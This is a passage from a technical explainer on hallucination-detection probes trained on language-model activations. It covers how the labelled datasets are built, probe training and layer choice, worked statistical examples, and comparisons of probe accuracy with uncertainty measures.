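|---|---|---|---|
| 200 false entities | 161 | 0 | 39 |
| 800 true entities | 126 | 674 | 0 |

Of the 287 entities labelled "hallucinated", 126 are true, so 44% of those labels are wrong. The "supported" labels are all correct in this example. True entities are four times as common as false ones, so even a modest false positive rate labels many true entities "hallucinated".

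Suppose a perfect detector gives every false entity a higher score than every true one, and responds to nothing else. Its AUROC against these labels is only about 0.75 if the 39 missed errors count as "supported", and about 0.78 if they are left out of the test, as they are when Obeso and colleagues score only the extracted entities. The second figure comes from comparing a random entity labelled "hallucinated" with a random one labelled "supported". In 56% of these comparisons, the first entity is really false and the detector ranks it higher. In the other 44%, both entities are true, so the detector ranks the first higher half the time. The total is 0.56 + 0.22 = 0.78.

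The reported scores are higher. Linear probes for the two main models reached 0.85 and 0.87 on LongFact answers, and 0.87 and 0.89 on LongFact++ answers. Probes trained together with small adapters that modify the language model reached up to 0.93. These scores are possible only if the real labels are more accurate than the calculation assumes, or if the probes can predict some of the labelling mistakes.

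The calculation could easily be too pessimistic, because the 20% share of false entities is an assumption. A perfect detector would reach 0.87 on the extracted entities if 36% were false, and 0.93 if about 53% were. The audit's error rates also may not apply to real answers. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than a model's answer, which would make the labels on real answers less accurate. But the mistakes inserted for the audit were meant to be subtle, and a real hallucination such as an invented court case may be easier to notice than an inserted mistake such as a changed date.

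The probes may also predict some of Claude's labelling mistakes. Claude's instructions are to be sceptical of obscure claims and to use "Insufficient Information" when it cannot confirm one, a label that counts as hallucinated. Many of the 126 mislabelled entities could therefore be true but obscure. If the target model's activations reflect how familiar an entity is, a probe could match Claude's labels by flagging obscure entities whether or not they are false. Researchers could test this by checking a large sample of the entities that both Claude and the probe flag.

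Obeso and colleagues also relabelled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, a more capable model. The probes scored about 0.01 higher against the new labels, so they had not merely learned the quirks of Claude 4 Sonnet, the original labeller. But both models could still make the same mistakes about obscure entities, particularly if they were given the same instructions.

Random labelling mistakes harm training less than systematic ones because they largely cancel out over thousands of examples, whereas mistakes concentrated on obscure entities teach the probe to flag obscurity. Missed errors also do harm because their tokens enter the training data as "not hallucinated", although the training loss gives tokens outside marked entities a tenth of the usual weight. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a cheaper labelling model and has it critique each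 output several times, which reduces random mistakes but not those the model makes consistently.

### Labelling text that must follow a source

If a model has to base its answer on a supplied document, a checker can compare the two without searching the web. This is usual in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 such responses for *RAGTruth* by giving the same 2,965 prompts to each of six models. The prompts ask for answers to everyday questions, descriptions of businesses based on Yelp data, and summaries of news articles.

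Annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field were paid $25 an hour to mark the exact words in each response that its source did not support. For example, one source gave 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for ultrasound pictures, but the response gave 20 to 32 weeks. Annotators also recorded whether each marked passage contradicted the source or had no basis in it, and whether the problem was evident or subtle.

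RAGTruth measures faithfulness, but its annotators also tagged unsupported passages that may be true, so that researchers who define hallucination differently can exclude them. Another tag marks statements about fields left blank in the Yelp data. If the outdoor seating field is empty and the model writes that there is no outdoor seating, the statement is labelled baseless, though some researchers might accept it.

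Two people labelled every response. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on the marked passages, and a third review dealt with large differences. Both people can still miss the same error. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examined 1,546 cases in which a refined version of the labels differs from the original. In 676 of them, the original annotators marked nothing, but the refined version marks at least one passage. About 39% of the newly marked passages generalise beyond the source, and another 25% contain numerical or logical errors.

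People who label such text make mistakes even after training. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators with two rounds of training were about 77% accurate individually. When two of them agreed, their shared label was correct 89% of the time. Claude agreed with one person on 84% of 50 entities, but its error rate isn't necessarily 16%, because the person may have been wrong in some of the cases where they disagreed.

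RAGTruth also has a confounder that better annotation would not remove. Models hallucinated in 68.6% of the business descriptions but in only about 30% of the other responses. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that features of the task may therefore correlate with the label. A rule that flags only the business descriptions would catch 56% of the hallucinated responses and flag 19% of the clean ones, for an AUROC of 0.68. The label also correlates with which model wrote the response, since 66% of Mistral-7B's responses contain a hallucination and only 14% of GPT-4's do.

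The six models date from 2023, so their errors may not resemble those of newer models. *LEMON* (2026) adds responses from three later models and uses the language model Qwen2.5-32B to mark the unsupported passages. A token counts as incorrect if any of its characters falls inside a marked passage. Labelling with a model is much cheaper than hiring annotators again, but comparing the old models with the new ones then also means comparing human labels with machine labels.

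In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) built two datasets for each of three tasks, which allows a comparison of real errors with artificial ones. For the "organic" set, Llama-2-13B summarised news articles, replied in conversations using a supplied fact, and described restaurants from lists of attributes. The researchers chose the number of worked examples in each prompt so that the model would produce both faithful and unfaithful text. Three annotators then marked the smallest passages that would have to change to make each response faithful, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two annotators marked it.

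For the "synthetic" set, people wrote the responses and the researchers created a mismatch with the source. The news part comes from an existing dataset in which people edited reference summaries to introduce errors. For the other two tasks, conversation and restaurant descriptions, the researchers kept the response and changed the source. For example, one reply describes Elvis as one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, while the altered source describes him as one of the "least well-known". For restaurants, a program removed or replaced attributes in the source list, so a description might mention a pub that was no longer listed. ChatGPT drafted the changes to the conversational facts, but so many of its edits needed correction that CH-Wang and colleagues later called the process inefficient.

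| Task | Organic responses | Share with a hallucination | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Synthetic responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 4,684 | 28% | 0.39 | 1,778 |
| Conversation | 924 | 70% | 0.50 | 2,846 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 4,998 | 54% | 0.55 | 9,950 |

Half of the synthetic responses in each task contain a hallucination. Changing the source instead of the response keeps the response's natural wording, which therefore reveals little about its label. But the model wrote none of this text, and CH-Wang and colleagues found that training on it could not replace training on the model's own errors.

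Agreement on the organic responses was only moderate, and lowest for news summaries, which annotators had to compare with a whole article. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 0.81 that Valjakka and colleagues obtained on trivia. Still, the gap suggests that long text is much harder for people to label than short answers.

### How do these corpora compare with written statements?

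| Corpus | Main cost | Source of the errors | Typical label problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from tables | Finding or making a table | A program | A swap that happens to be true |
| Sampled trivia answers | Generating and matching answers | The model under study | Rewordings, refusals and extra details marked wrong |
| Long answers with web search | A strong model and many searches per answer | The model under study | True entities flagged, false ones overlooked |
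| Human-marked responses to a source | Annotators' time | The models that wrote the responses | Missed passages, disagreement about boundaries |

Human annotation is probably the most expensive labelling method. Reading each RAGTruth response twice takes 35,580 readings. If each reading took five minutes and annotators earned $25 an hour, the wages would be about $74,000, not counting any third reviews. *Grounding Probes* reduces the passages that annotators marked to one label per response, so a response with a single unsupported phrase gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout.

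Trivia answers are almost as easy to label as table statements and contain the model's real mistakes, but each involves only one fact. Long answers are closer to what people ask chatbots to write, but their labels are the least certain.

A dataset of a model's own answers also lacks the matched true–false pairs that can be built from written statements. Models make more mistakes about obscure subjects than famous ones, so obscurity is correlated with the false label. Sampling many answers to the same question partly restores the balance, but only if the model gets some of them right and others wrong.

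## How is a probe trained, step by step?

Training turns a set of labelled texts into a list of weights, a constant and a threshold. The researcher runs each text through the language model, saves the activations at a chosen token and layer, rescales them, fits the weights and decides which scores count as a warning.

Running the model is usually the slow part. Each text needs one forward pass, which yields the vectors from every layer. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, the activations at one token in each of 10,000 statements take up about 5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Fitting linear probes to saved activations is quick, so researchers can try many layers.

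### Choosing a token

For a single statement, researchers usually take the activations at the end because these can reflect the whole sentence. Azaria and Mitchell used the final word, and Marks and Tegmark used the full stop. When Marks and Tegmark tried the last word instead, the main pattern in the activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Using the full stop removes this source of variation because it is the same token in every statement.

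When the text is an answer to a question, researchers can take activations from more positions, including the one just before the answer begins. For trivia answers, Obeso and colleagues score only the tokens that name the answer, such as the name of a person or city, and keep the highest score. Bhandari and colleagues append the word "True" or "False" to the model's answer and use the activations at that word.

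*Grounding Probes* averages the activations over the whole response instead of picking one token. It leaves out the question and the source passage because those tokens are the same for faithful and unfaithful responses to the same passage. But averaging probably weakens the signal from an error that affects only a few words of a long response.

A probe trained at one position may not work at another. Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural networks at the appended word and tested them at the end of answers with nothing appended. AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.70 for Gemma-2-2B and was not significantly better than guessing for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B.

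In longer texts, the activations at the end of a sentence also reflect the sentences before it. Azaria and Mitchell suggest subtracting the activations from the end of the previous sentence, both when training the probe and when using it, but they did not test this.

### Choosing a layer

The best layer varies with the model and the text. In Azaria and Mitchell's tests on unseen topics, average accuracy for OPT-6.7b peaked at 71% at layer 20 of 32, compared with 65% at the middle layer and 64% at the last. For LLaMA2-7b, the middle layer was the best of the five they tried, at 83%, and the last was the worst, at 71%. On sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated itself, its best layer was 28 instead of 20, and Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for the change.

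Researchers usually choose a layer by fitting a probe at each one and comparing the probes' scores on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of both training and the final test. Choosing the layer by test score would make the probe look better than it is, because the highest score is partly luck. The validation data should resemble the text the probe will run on, because a layer chosen using pre-written statements may be a poor choice for sentences the model generates.

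Researchers have looked for rules to replace this search. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, the best layer for scoring a finished answer was typically 7 to 11 layers from the end, in models with 28, 36 and 64 layers. These figures are medians over three datasets, and the best distance ranged from 3 layers for medical questions to 15 for trivia. Obeso and colleagues use the layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B.

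Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much such rules reduce a probe's performance on three models and three datasets of written answers. The best single layer gave an average AUROC of 0.952, the middle layer 0.941 and the last layer 0.918. Their method, LayerMix, ranks the layers by cross-validation (training on part of the data and scoring the rest, in rotation), then averages the outputs of probes on the top five layers. It reached 0.954.

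A more elaborate option is to train a small transformer to combine the layers. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues compress the vector from each layer to 128 numbers and feed these to the transformer as a sequence. On the most likely answers of five models, this raised average AUROC by 0.001 to 0.025 over a linear probe. But the linear probe used the last layer, which is often a poor choice. When Lee and colleagues ran the method on their own data, it scored 0.928, lower than a probe on a single well-chosen layer.

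### Standardising the activations

Some coordinates of an activation vector vary much more than others. Standardising puts them on the same scale by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

z = (h − m) / s

Both m and s come from the training data alone, so no information from the test set enters the probe. Rescaling matters when training penalises large weights, as described below. A coordinate with small values would otherwise need a large weight to have much influence, and the penalty would discourage its use.

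Standardising adds no work when the probe runs, because it can be folded into the probe's weights and constant. For example, suppose a coordinate h has mean 2 and standard deviation 4, and its weight after standardising is 0.5. It contributes 0.5 × (h − 2)/4 = 0.125h − 0.25, so using a weight of 0.125 on the raw activation and subtracting 0.25 from the constant gives the same result. *Grounding Probes* folds all its preprocessing into one weighted sum this way.

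### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression is the most common way to fit a linear probe. Let y be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and let p = σ(w·h + b) be the probe's output. The loss for one statement is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This loss, called binary cross-entropy, is close to zero when p is close to the label and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong label. A program adjusts w and b to minimise the total loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)|w|², where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

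The penalty is important because activation vectors are long, so a linear probe can have more weights than training examples. Such a probe can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Lee and colleagues trained on about 3,300 TruthfulQA answers at a time, four-fifths of their 4,135, while a probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights. On instruction-tuned models, making the penalty a thousand times stronger raised the average AUROC of their best-layer probes from 0.935 to 0.957.

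The difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. Its weights are the mean activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones:

w = μ_T − μ_F

Setting b = −w·(μ_T + μ_F)/2 puts the dividing line halfway between the two means. A high score then indicates truth, and reversing the subtraction makes a high score indicate hallucination instead. This probe has so little to estimate that it can work from very few labels, and *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses fifty.

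The difference-of-means probe ignores how activations vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this variation:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_T − μ_F)

b = −w·(μ_T + μ_F)/2 + log(π_T/π_F)

π_T and π_F are the shares of true and false statements, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate within a class and the covariance of each pair of coordinates. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. If the activations in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance, no probe can separate the classes better. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction in that case, given unlimited data.

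The covariance matrix is hard to estimate. For Llama-3.2-3B, whose vectors each contain 3,072 numbers, the matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries. Bhandari and colleagues calculate that with 20,000 examples, the estimated variances would range from 0.37 to 1.94 even if the true variance were 1 in every direction. Inverting the matrix then gives too much weight to the directions whose variance is underestimated. Using all 1.22 million of their training examples instead of 20,000 raised the test AUROC of their LDA probe for this model from 0.56 to 0.61.

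With less data, a common remedy is shrinkage, which multiplies the estimated correlations between coordinates by a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the probe ignores correlations. A related method, rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance, can make the probe worse. When Lee and colleagues did this before logistic regression, AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790 because the rescaling amplified directions that contained mostly noise.

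### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activation vectors have only two coordinates, with a mean of (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. Within each class, each coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.8.

The difference of means is (2, 0), so the simple probe uses the first coordinate and ignores the second. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes and is useless by itself. But because the two rise and fall together, it reveals much of the noise in the first. The inverse covariance matrix is

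Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

with a semicolon between its rows. Multiplying it by (2, 0) gives weights of about (5.6, −4.4). Dividing both by 5.6 doesn't change the ranking, so the corrected probe's score is the first coordinate minus 0.8 times the second.

Consider a true statement at (−0.2, −1.5). The simple probe scores it −0.2 and classifies it as false. The corrected probe scores it −0.2 + 1.2 = 1.0 and classifies it as true. The low second coordinate indicates that noise has lowered the first.

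For Gaussian classes, the AUROC is Φ(D/(s√2)), where D is the distance between the two classes' mean scores, s is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both probes have D = 2. The simple probe has s = 1, so its AUROC is 0.92. The corrected probe has s = 0.6, so its AUROC is 0.99.

Now suppose the second coordinate is 1.5 higher for every statement in some new data, perhaps because it reflects sentence length and the new sentences are longer. The corrected probe's scores all fall by 1.2. True statements then average −0.2, so the probe classifies 63% of them as false at the old threshold of 0. The simple probe doesn't use the second coordinate, so its scores don't change.

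| | Difference of means | Corrected (LDA) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the original data | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| True statements called false, original data | 16% | 5% |
| True statements called false after the shift | 16% | 63% |
| AUROC after the shift | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| AUROC if the correlation changes to −0.8 instead | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The shift leaves the ranking intact, so moving the threshold to −1.2 fully repairs the corrected probe. But if the correlation reverses, subtracting the second coordinate adds noise instead of removing it, and no threshold can restore the lost AUROC. A shift in the first coordinate would harm both the simple probe and the corrected one.

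For this reason, Marks and Tegmark used the covariance correction only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, and otherwise used the plain difference of means. They also centred the activations by subtracting their mean, which would undo the shift in this example. But centring requires a batch of new data with a similar mix of true and false statements. If 90% of the new statements were true, centring would put true statements so close to the dividing line that the corrected probe would still classify 37% of them as false.

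### Setting the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is reasonable only if scores on new text are distributed like those on the training text. This condition failed for Azaria and Mitchell, who trained a classifier on written statements and tested it on 245 sentences from OPT-6.7b. About half the sentences were true, but the classifier classified roughly 70% as true. The researchers then used the labels on 30% of the sentences, about 74, to choose a new threshold and tested on the rest. For layer 28, the average threshold was 0.88, and accuracy rose from 64% to 71%, a modest gain that required no retraining.

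The best threshold depends on what the user wants. To limit false alarms to 10%, a researcher can set the threshold so that only a tenth of correct validation items have hallucination scores above it. Suresh and colleagues instead choose the threshold with the highest macro-F1 on validation data. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are hallucinations) with recall (the share of hallucinations that are flagged), and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for hallucinations and the F1 for correct answers.

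### The SAPLMA network

Azaria and Mitchell call their classifier SAPLMA, short for Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations. It passes the vector of 4,096 activations through hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU). A logistic function then turns the last 64 values into the probability that the statement is true.

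Replacing negative values with zero makes a curved boundary between true and false possible, which a linear probe can't produce. The network is also much larger, with about 1.09 million weights and constants compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on the same vector. Azaria and Mitchell trained it for five passes through the data using Adam, a standard optimiser, and did not tune these settings. They repeated the training three times from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

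A network of this size could memorise its few thousand training statements. To test for this, Azaria and Mitchell trained it on randomly shuffled labels. Its accuracy on the training data was then 62.5%, compared with 86.4% for the real labels. This suggests that the network memorises somewhat under this short training schedule but mostly fits a real pattern. The test doesn't show whether that pattern is truth or something correlated with it.

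### Training a probe to score every token

Obeso and colleagues want a score for each token, but their labels apply to whole entities, even if only the last digits of "born in 2002" are wrong. Their loss has one term for tokens and another for entities:

loss = (1 − ω) × [sum over tokens of a_i × BCE(y_i, p_i)] + ω × [sum over entities of BCE(y_s, highest p_i in s)]

BCE is binary cross-entropy, and a label of 1 means hallucinated. The weight a_i is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for other tokens, which would otherwise dominate the loss because there are so many of them.

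Suppose the probe gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the date is false, the unweighted token losses add up to 6.3, mostly from the three low scores. The entity term uses only the highest score and is 0.1, so it barely penalizes a probe that flags just the wrong digits. If the date is correct, the same scores give an entity loss of 2.3. The entity loss for a correct entity is low only when all its tokens have low scores.

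The share ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At the start, the highest-scoring token is mostly arbitrary, and the token term provides a signal for every token. Later, the entity term lets the probe concentrate on the most informative token. Because ω reaches 1, the loss no longer penalises high scores outside the marked entities by the end of training. The main tests score only marked entities, so they don't measure false alarms elsewhere, but these would affect a system that stops whenever any token's score exceeds a threshold.

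### Changing the model to help the probe

Obeso and colleagues also trained probes together with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter adds a small trainable correction to one of the model's weight matrices. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so a rank-16 correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The researchers put adapters in every layer before the probe, so training can alter the activations to make hallucinations easier to detect.

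The adapters also change what the model writes. To measure this for Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues calculated the KL divergence, which measures how much the adapted model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's. They also had GPT-4.1 compare the two models' replies and tested both models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Probe | AUROC on LongFact | KL divergence | Win rate against the original model | MMLU accuracy |
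|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, model unchanged | 0.854 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| LoRA, no restraint | 0.894 | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, default setting | 0.894 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| LoRA, strong KL penalty | 0.890 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The default setting adds a small amount of ordinary next-token training, which halved the divergence but left the win rate just as low. The KL penalty works better because it penalises the divergence directly. Giving it half the weight of the total loss kept nearly all the gain in AUROC without measurable harm to the win rate or the MMLU score. Most of the LoRA results in the paper, including its main table, use the default setting, so they come from models that write noticeably worse replies than the original. The table suggests that a version without this decline would score almost as well.

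*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a linear probe together with a few extra vectors, which it inserts among the text's input vectors. With five vectors of 4,096 entries each, there are about 25,000 numbers to train, including the probe. On trivia answers from Qwen3-8B, this method raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86, and it reliably beat a plain linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Training can't use saved activations, because the activations change whenever the inserted vectors do. Training took about 85 minutes on one GPU for Qwen3-8B on trivia and 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on maths problems. The inserted vectors also change the model's later computations, so a system that must preserve the model's original answer has to process the finished text a second time.

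### Is a linear probe enough?

Lee and colleagues compared logistic regression with a network of 256 hidden units on nine combinations of model and dataset, and found that the AUROCs never differed by more than 0.002. Aiersilan found that networks rarely beat linear probes by more than 0.01 on four benchmarks. By contrast, Bhandari and colleagues found that networks beat the best linear probe by 0.05 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.08 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.10 for Qwen2.5-3B.

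Lee and colleagues argue that networks can appear better than a linear probe when the probe has too little data to estimate the covariance matrix. This can't explain Bhandari and colleagues' result, because they had hundreds of training examples for every coordinate, and shrinkage changed their LDA scores by at most 0.01. However, the two studies differ in several other ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues |
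|---|---|---|
| Text | Written answers, true and false in pairs | The models' own answers |
| What the probe predicts | Whether the answer is true | Whether an appended "True" or "False" is right |
| Model size | 7 to 8 billion parameters | 2 to 3 billion parameters |
| Labelled examples | 4,135 to 20,000 per dataset | 643,000 to 1.22 million per model |
| AUROC of the best linear probe | 0.952 on average | 0.61 to 0.71 |

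Written falsehoods may differ from true answers in one consistent way that a linear probe captures easily, whereas a model's own errors may have many causes. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusion to paired written answers, and cite work by Liang and Wang in which neural networks did better than linear probes at scoring individual tokens of freely generated text.

Suresh and colleagues found evidence against this explanation. They also used models' own answers, but with ordinary right-or-wrong labels. When they trained and tested on each model's most likely answers, the linear and non-linear probes differed by at most 0.01 for all five models, so using a model's own answers is not enough to give networks a clear advantage.

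The unusual label seems a more likely reason. Bhandari and colleagues label a correct answer followed by "True" and a wrong answer followed by "False" as 1, and the other two combinations as 0. A probe can't succeed using the answer's length or style alone, because each answer is equally likely to have either label. But, as with the negated city statements, no weighted sum of "the answer is correct" and "the word is True" gives the right label in all four cases. A linear probe therefore works only to the extent that the language model has already compared the two, while a network probe can make the comparison itself.

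Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may be doing this. If so, a network could still use answer length as a stand-in for correctness and combine it with the appended word, so the labels would not have removed the confounder. A direct test would be to train both kinds of probe on the same answers at the same token, once with ordinary labels and once with the combined labels.

The amount of data could also matter. Lee and colleagues trained a network with about a million weights on at most 16,000 examples, which may have been too few to find a curved boundary even if one existed. Until someone separates these factors, a regularised linear probe is a sensible default, and a network is worth using if it does better on validation data from the intended task.

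### How many dimensions does the signal need?

Lee and colleagues describe the signal as "overwhelmingly dominated by a single mean-shift component". Their main evidence is that detection falls to chance, an AUROC of 0.499, when they remove the difference-of-means direction from the activations. But this drop is close to mathematically necessary, because removing that direction makes the two class means equal and leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to separate. In the two-dimensional example, removing the first coordinate would also reduce AUROC to 0.5, even though adding the second coordinate to the first raises it from 0.92 to 0.99.

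They also measured three linear probes. The plain difference of means had an AUROC of 0.834, LDA with shrinkage 0.920 and regularised logistic regression 0.952. The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 shows that the best direction for separating the classes differs from the line between their means, as it does in the example. It doesn't show that truth occupies many dimensions, because each probe scores text along a single direction.

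Bhandari and colleagues retrained their network on only the directions, out of 2,304, along which Gemma-2-2B's activations are largest overall.

| Directions kept | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 (all) | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.69 | Not significant |
| 2 | 0.58 | Not significant |

The researchers trained the probe only on TriviaQA. A few dozen directions keep most of the signal on that dataset, but performance on PopQA's obscure subjects drops sharply with fewer than 256 directions. A researcher who tested only on TriviaQA could therefore discard directions that the probe needs elsewhere.

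The signal itself need not have 256 dimensions. The method keeps the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not they relate to truth, so it can discard a useful direction because activations vary little along it. Lee and colleagues found that the mean difference accounts for less than 3% of the total variance in their data. When they used the labels to choose directions, five directions gave an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.929 for the 100 directions of greatest variance.

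## How accurate is a probe on familiar data, and is that enough to act on?

Most published scores come from test data of the same kind as the training data. Probes usually do worse on unfamiliar text, so a user can treat these scores as close to the best case.

### Written statements and answers

On unseen topics from the True-False dataset, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. An identical classifier trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and much smaller language model, reached only 54%. This suggests that wording alone did little to predict whether statements on a new topic were true.

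The accuracies behind these averages vary widely by topic. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements. With OPT-6.7b, it was 81% on both cities and companies, but about 61% on animals and 62% on elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training data contained much more about cities and companies. If so, some of the errors come from information the language model lacks, and a better probe could not fix them.

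*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same sentences. Its method trains a probe at every layer and averages the scores. AUROC ranged from 0.95 for Llama-2-7B to 0.985 for Qwen2.5-32B. These figures are not directly comparable with the 83% accuracy, because AUROC is a different measure and a random split put sentences on every topic into the training data. Averaging the layers explains little of the difference, since a single layer of Llama-2-7B reached 0.94.

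Aiersilan reported even higher scores in June 2026 for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best probes reached at least 0.997 on HaluEval, 0.92 to 0.96 on FEVER and 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA. HaluEval's wrong answers are much longer than its right ones, so the probes may be detecting mainly length there rather than truth. Each dataset had only 400 items, about 80 of them for testing, and the scores come from the best-scoring layer, so luck probably raised them slightly.

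A probe with an AUROC above 0.9 can still make many mistakes. With a threshold of 0.5, the same probes classified only 80% to 83% of the TruthfulQA answers correctly.

### A model's own answers

Probes tend to score lower when the model wrote the answers itself. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.77 on trivia answers from three Qwen3 models, and it did no better on the model with 32 billion parameters than on the one with 0.6 billion. On maths and medical questions, when trained on data from the same dataset, it scored between 0.51 and 0.82.

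Obeso and colleagues report much higher trivia scores for their linear probes than those in the Qwen3 test, with 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.95 for Llama-3.3-70B. But they removed every question that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, while the Qwen3 test kept them. This filter probably explains much of the gap, although the models and the choice of token also differ.

Guo and colleagues set a harder task, predicting before a model had written anything whether it would answer a TruthfulQA question wrongly. GPT-5.4 judged the answers, and AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.81 across the six models. A probe used before the model answers can estimate only how likely the question is to produce an error, so it can't tell whether a particular guess will turn out to be right.

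On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and their LoRA probe, which also modifies the language model, reached 0.90. Both were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models. Probes for three other models, each trained on only 2,000 long answers, scored nearly as well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 for linear probes and 0.87 to 0.89 for LoRA probes. Accuracy was broadly similar for dates, people, organisations and other types of entity.

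Han and colleagues (2025) also developed linear probes for long text, but theirs score whole claims instead of entities. Guo and colleagues used this method as a baseline on short statements, where its results were erratic. On the True-False sentences, its AUROC was 0.98 with Mistral-Small-24B and 0.53 with Llama-2-7B. These results are weak evidence about the method itself, because it was designed for long text, but the spread shows how much a probe's score can depend on the model and the implementation.

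### How do the rival detectors compare?

Obeso and colleagues ran their probes and three uncertainty measures on the same answers. The table gives AUROC on LongFact answers and on trivia.

| Detector | Long answers, 8B | Long answers, 70B | Trivia, 8B | Trivia, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
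| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The probes do clearly better on long answers, but on trivia questions answered by the 8B model, plain entropy does better than the linear probe. At a 10% false positive rate, entropy catches 86% of the wrong answers and the probe catches 76%. Entropy also needs no labelled data, so it may be the better choice for short questions to a small model.

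Semantic entropy takes much more computation than a probe, especially in long text. Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before each entity, had the model write ten continuations, and asked GPT-4.1 which of them meant the same thing. For an answer with 13 entities, that would mean 130 continuations and 585 pairs to compare. The method may also suit this task poorly, because ten continuations of "Her books include" could name ten different real books, producing high entropy without any error.

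The comparison slightly favours the probes, because they could learn Claude's labelling habits from their training data. The uncertainty measures had no such opportunity.

Asking a model to check its own answers works moderately well on trivia. Obeso and colleagues showed each model a sentence from its own answer and asked it whether the sentence contained a hallucination. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models to answer this question barely helped. The 70B model did substantially better than the 8B model, so these figures may underestimate what newer models can do.

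*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that uncertainty measures (output probability and entropy) could not reliably beat guessing at separating correct from incorrect claims in long answers. Obeso and colleagues may have got 0.71 to 0.76 because they scored entities rather than claims. A claim contains many words whose probabilities depend on phrasing, while an entity is often a name or a date. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks* also found that fine-tuning a language model as a detector worked best, whereas Obeso and colleagues gained little from it, so the benefit seems to depend on how the training is set up.

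### How many alarms would be right?

At a 10% false positive rate, the LoRA probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact answers. Whether that is good enough depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 entities are hallucinated. The probe would flag 72 of them, along with 90 of the 900 correct entities, so only 72 of the 162 flagged entities, or 44%, would be hallucinated.

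In general, if a share π of entities is false, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

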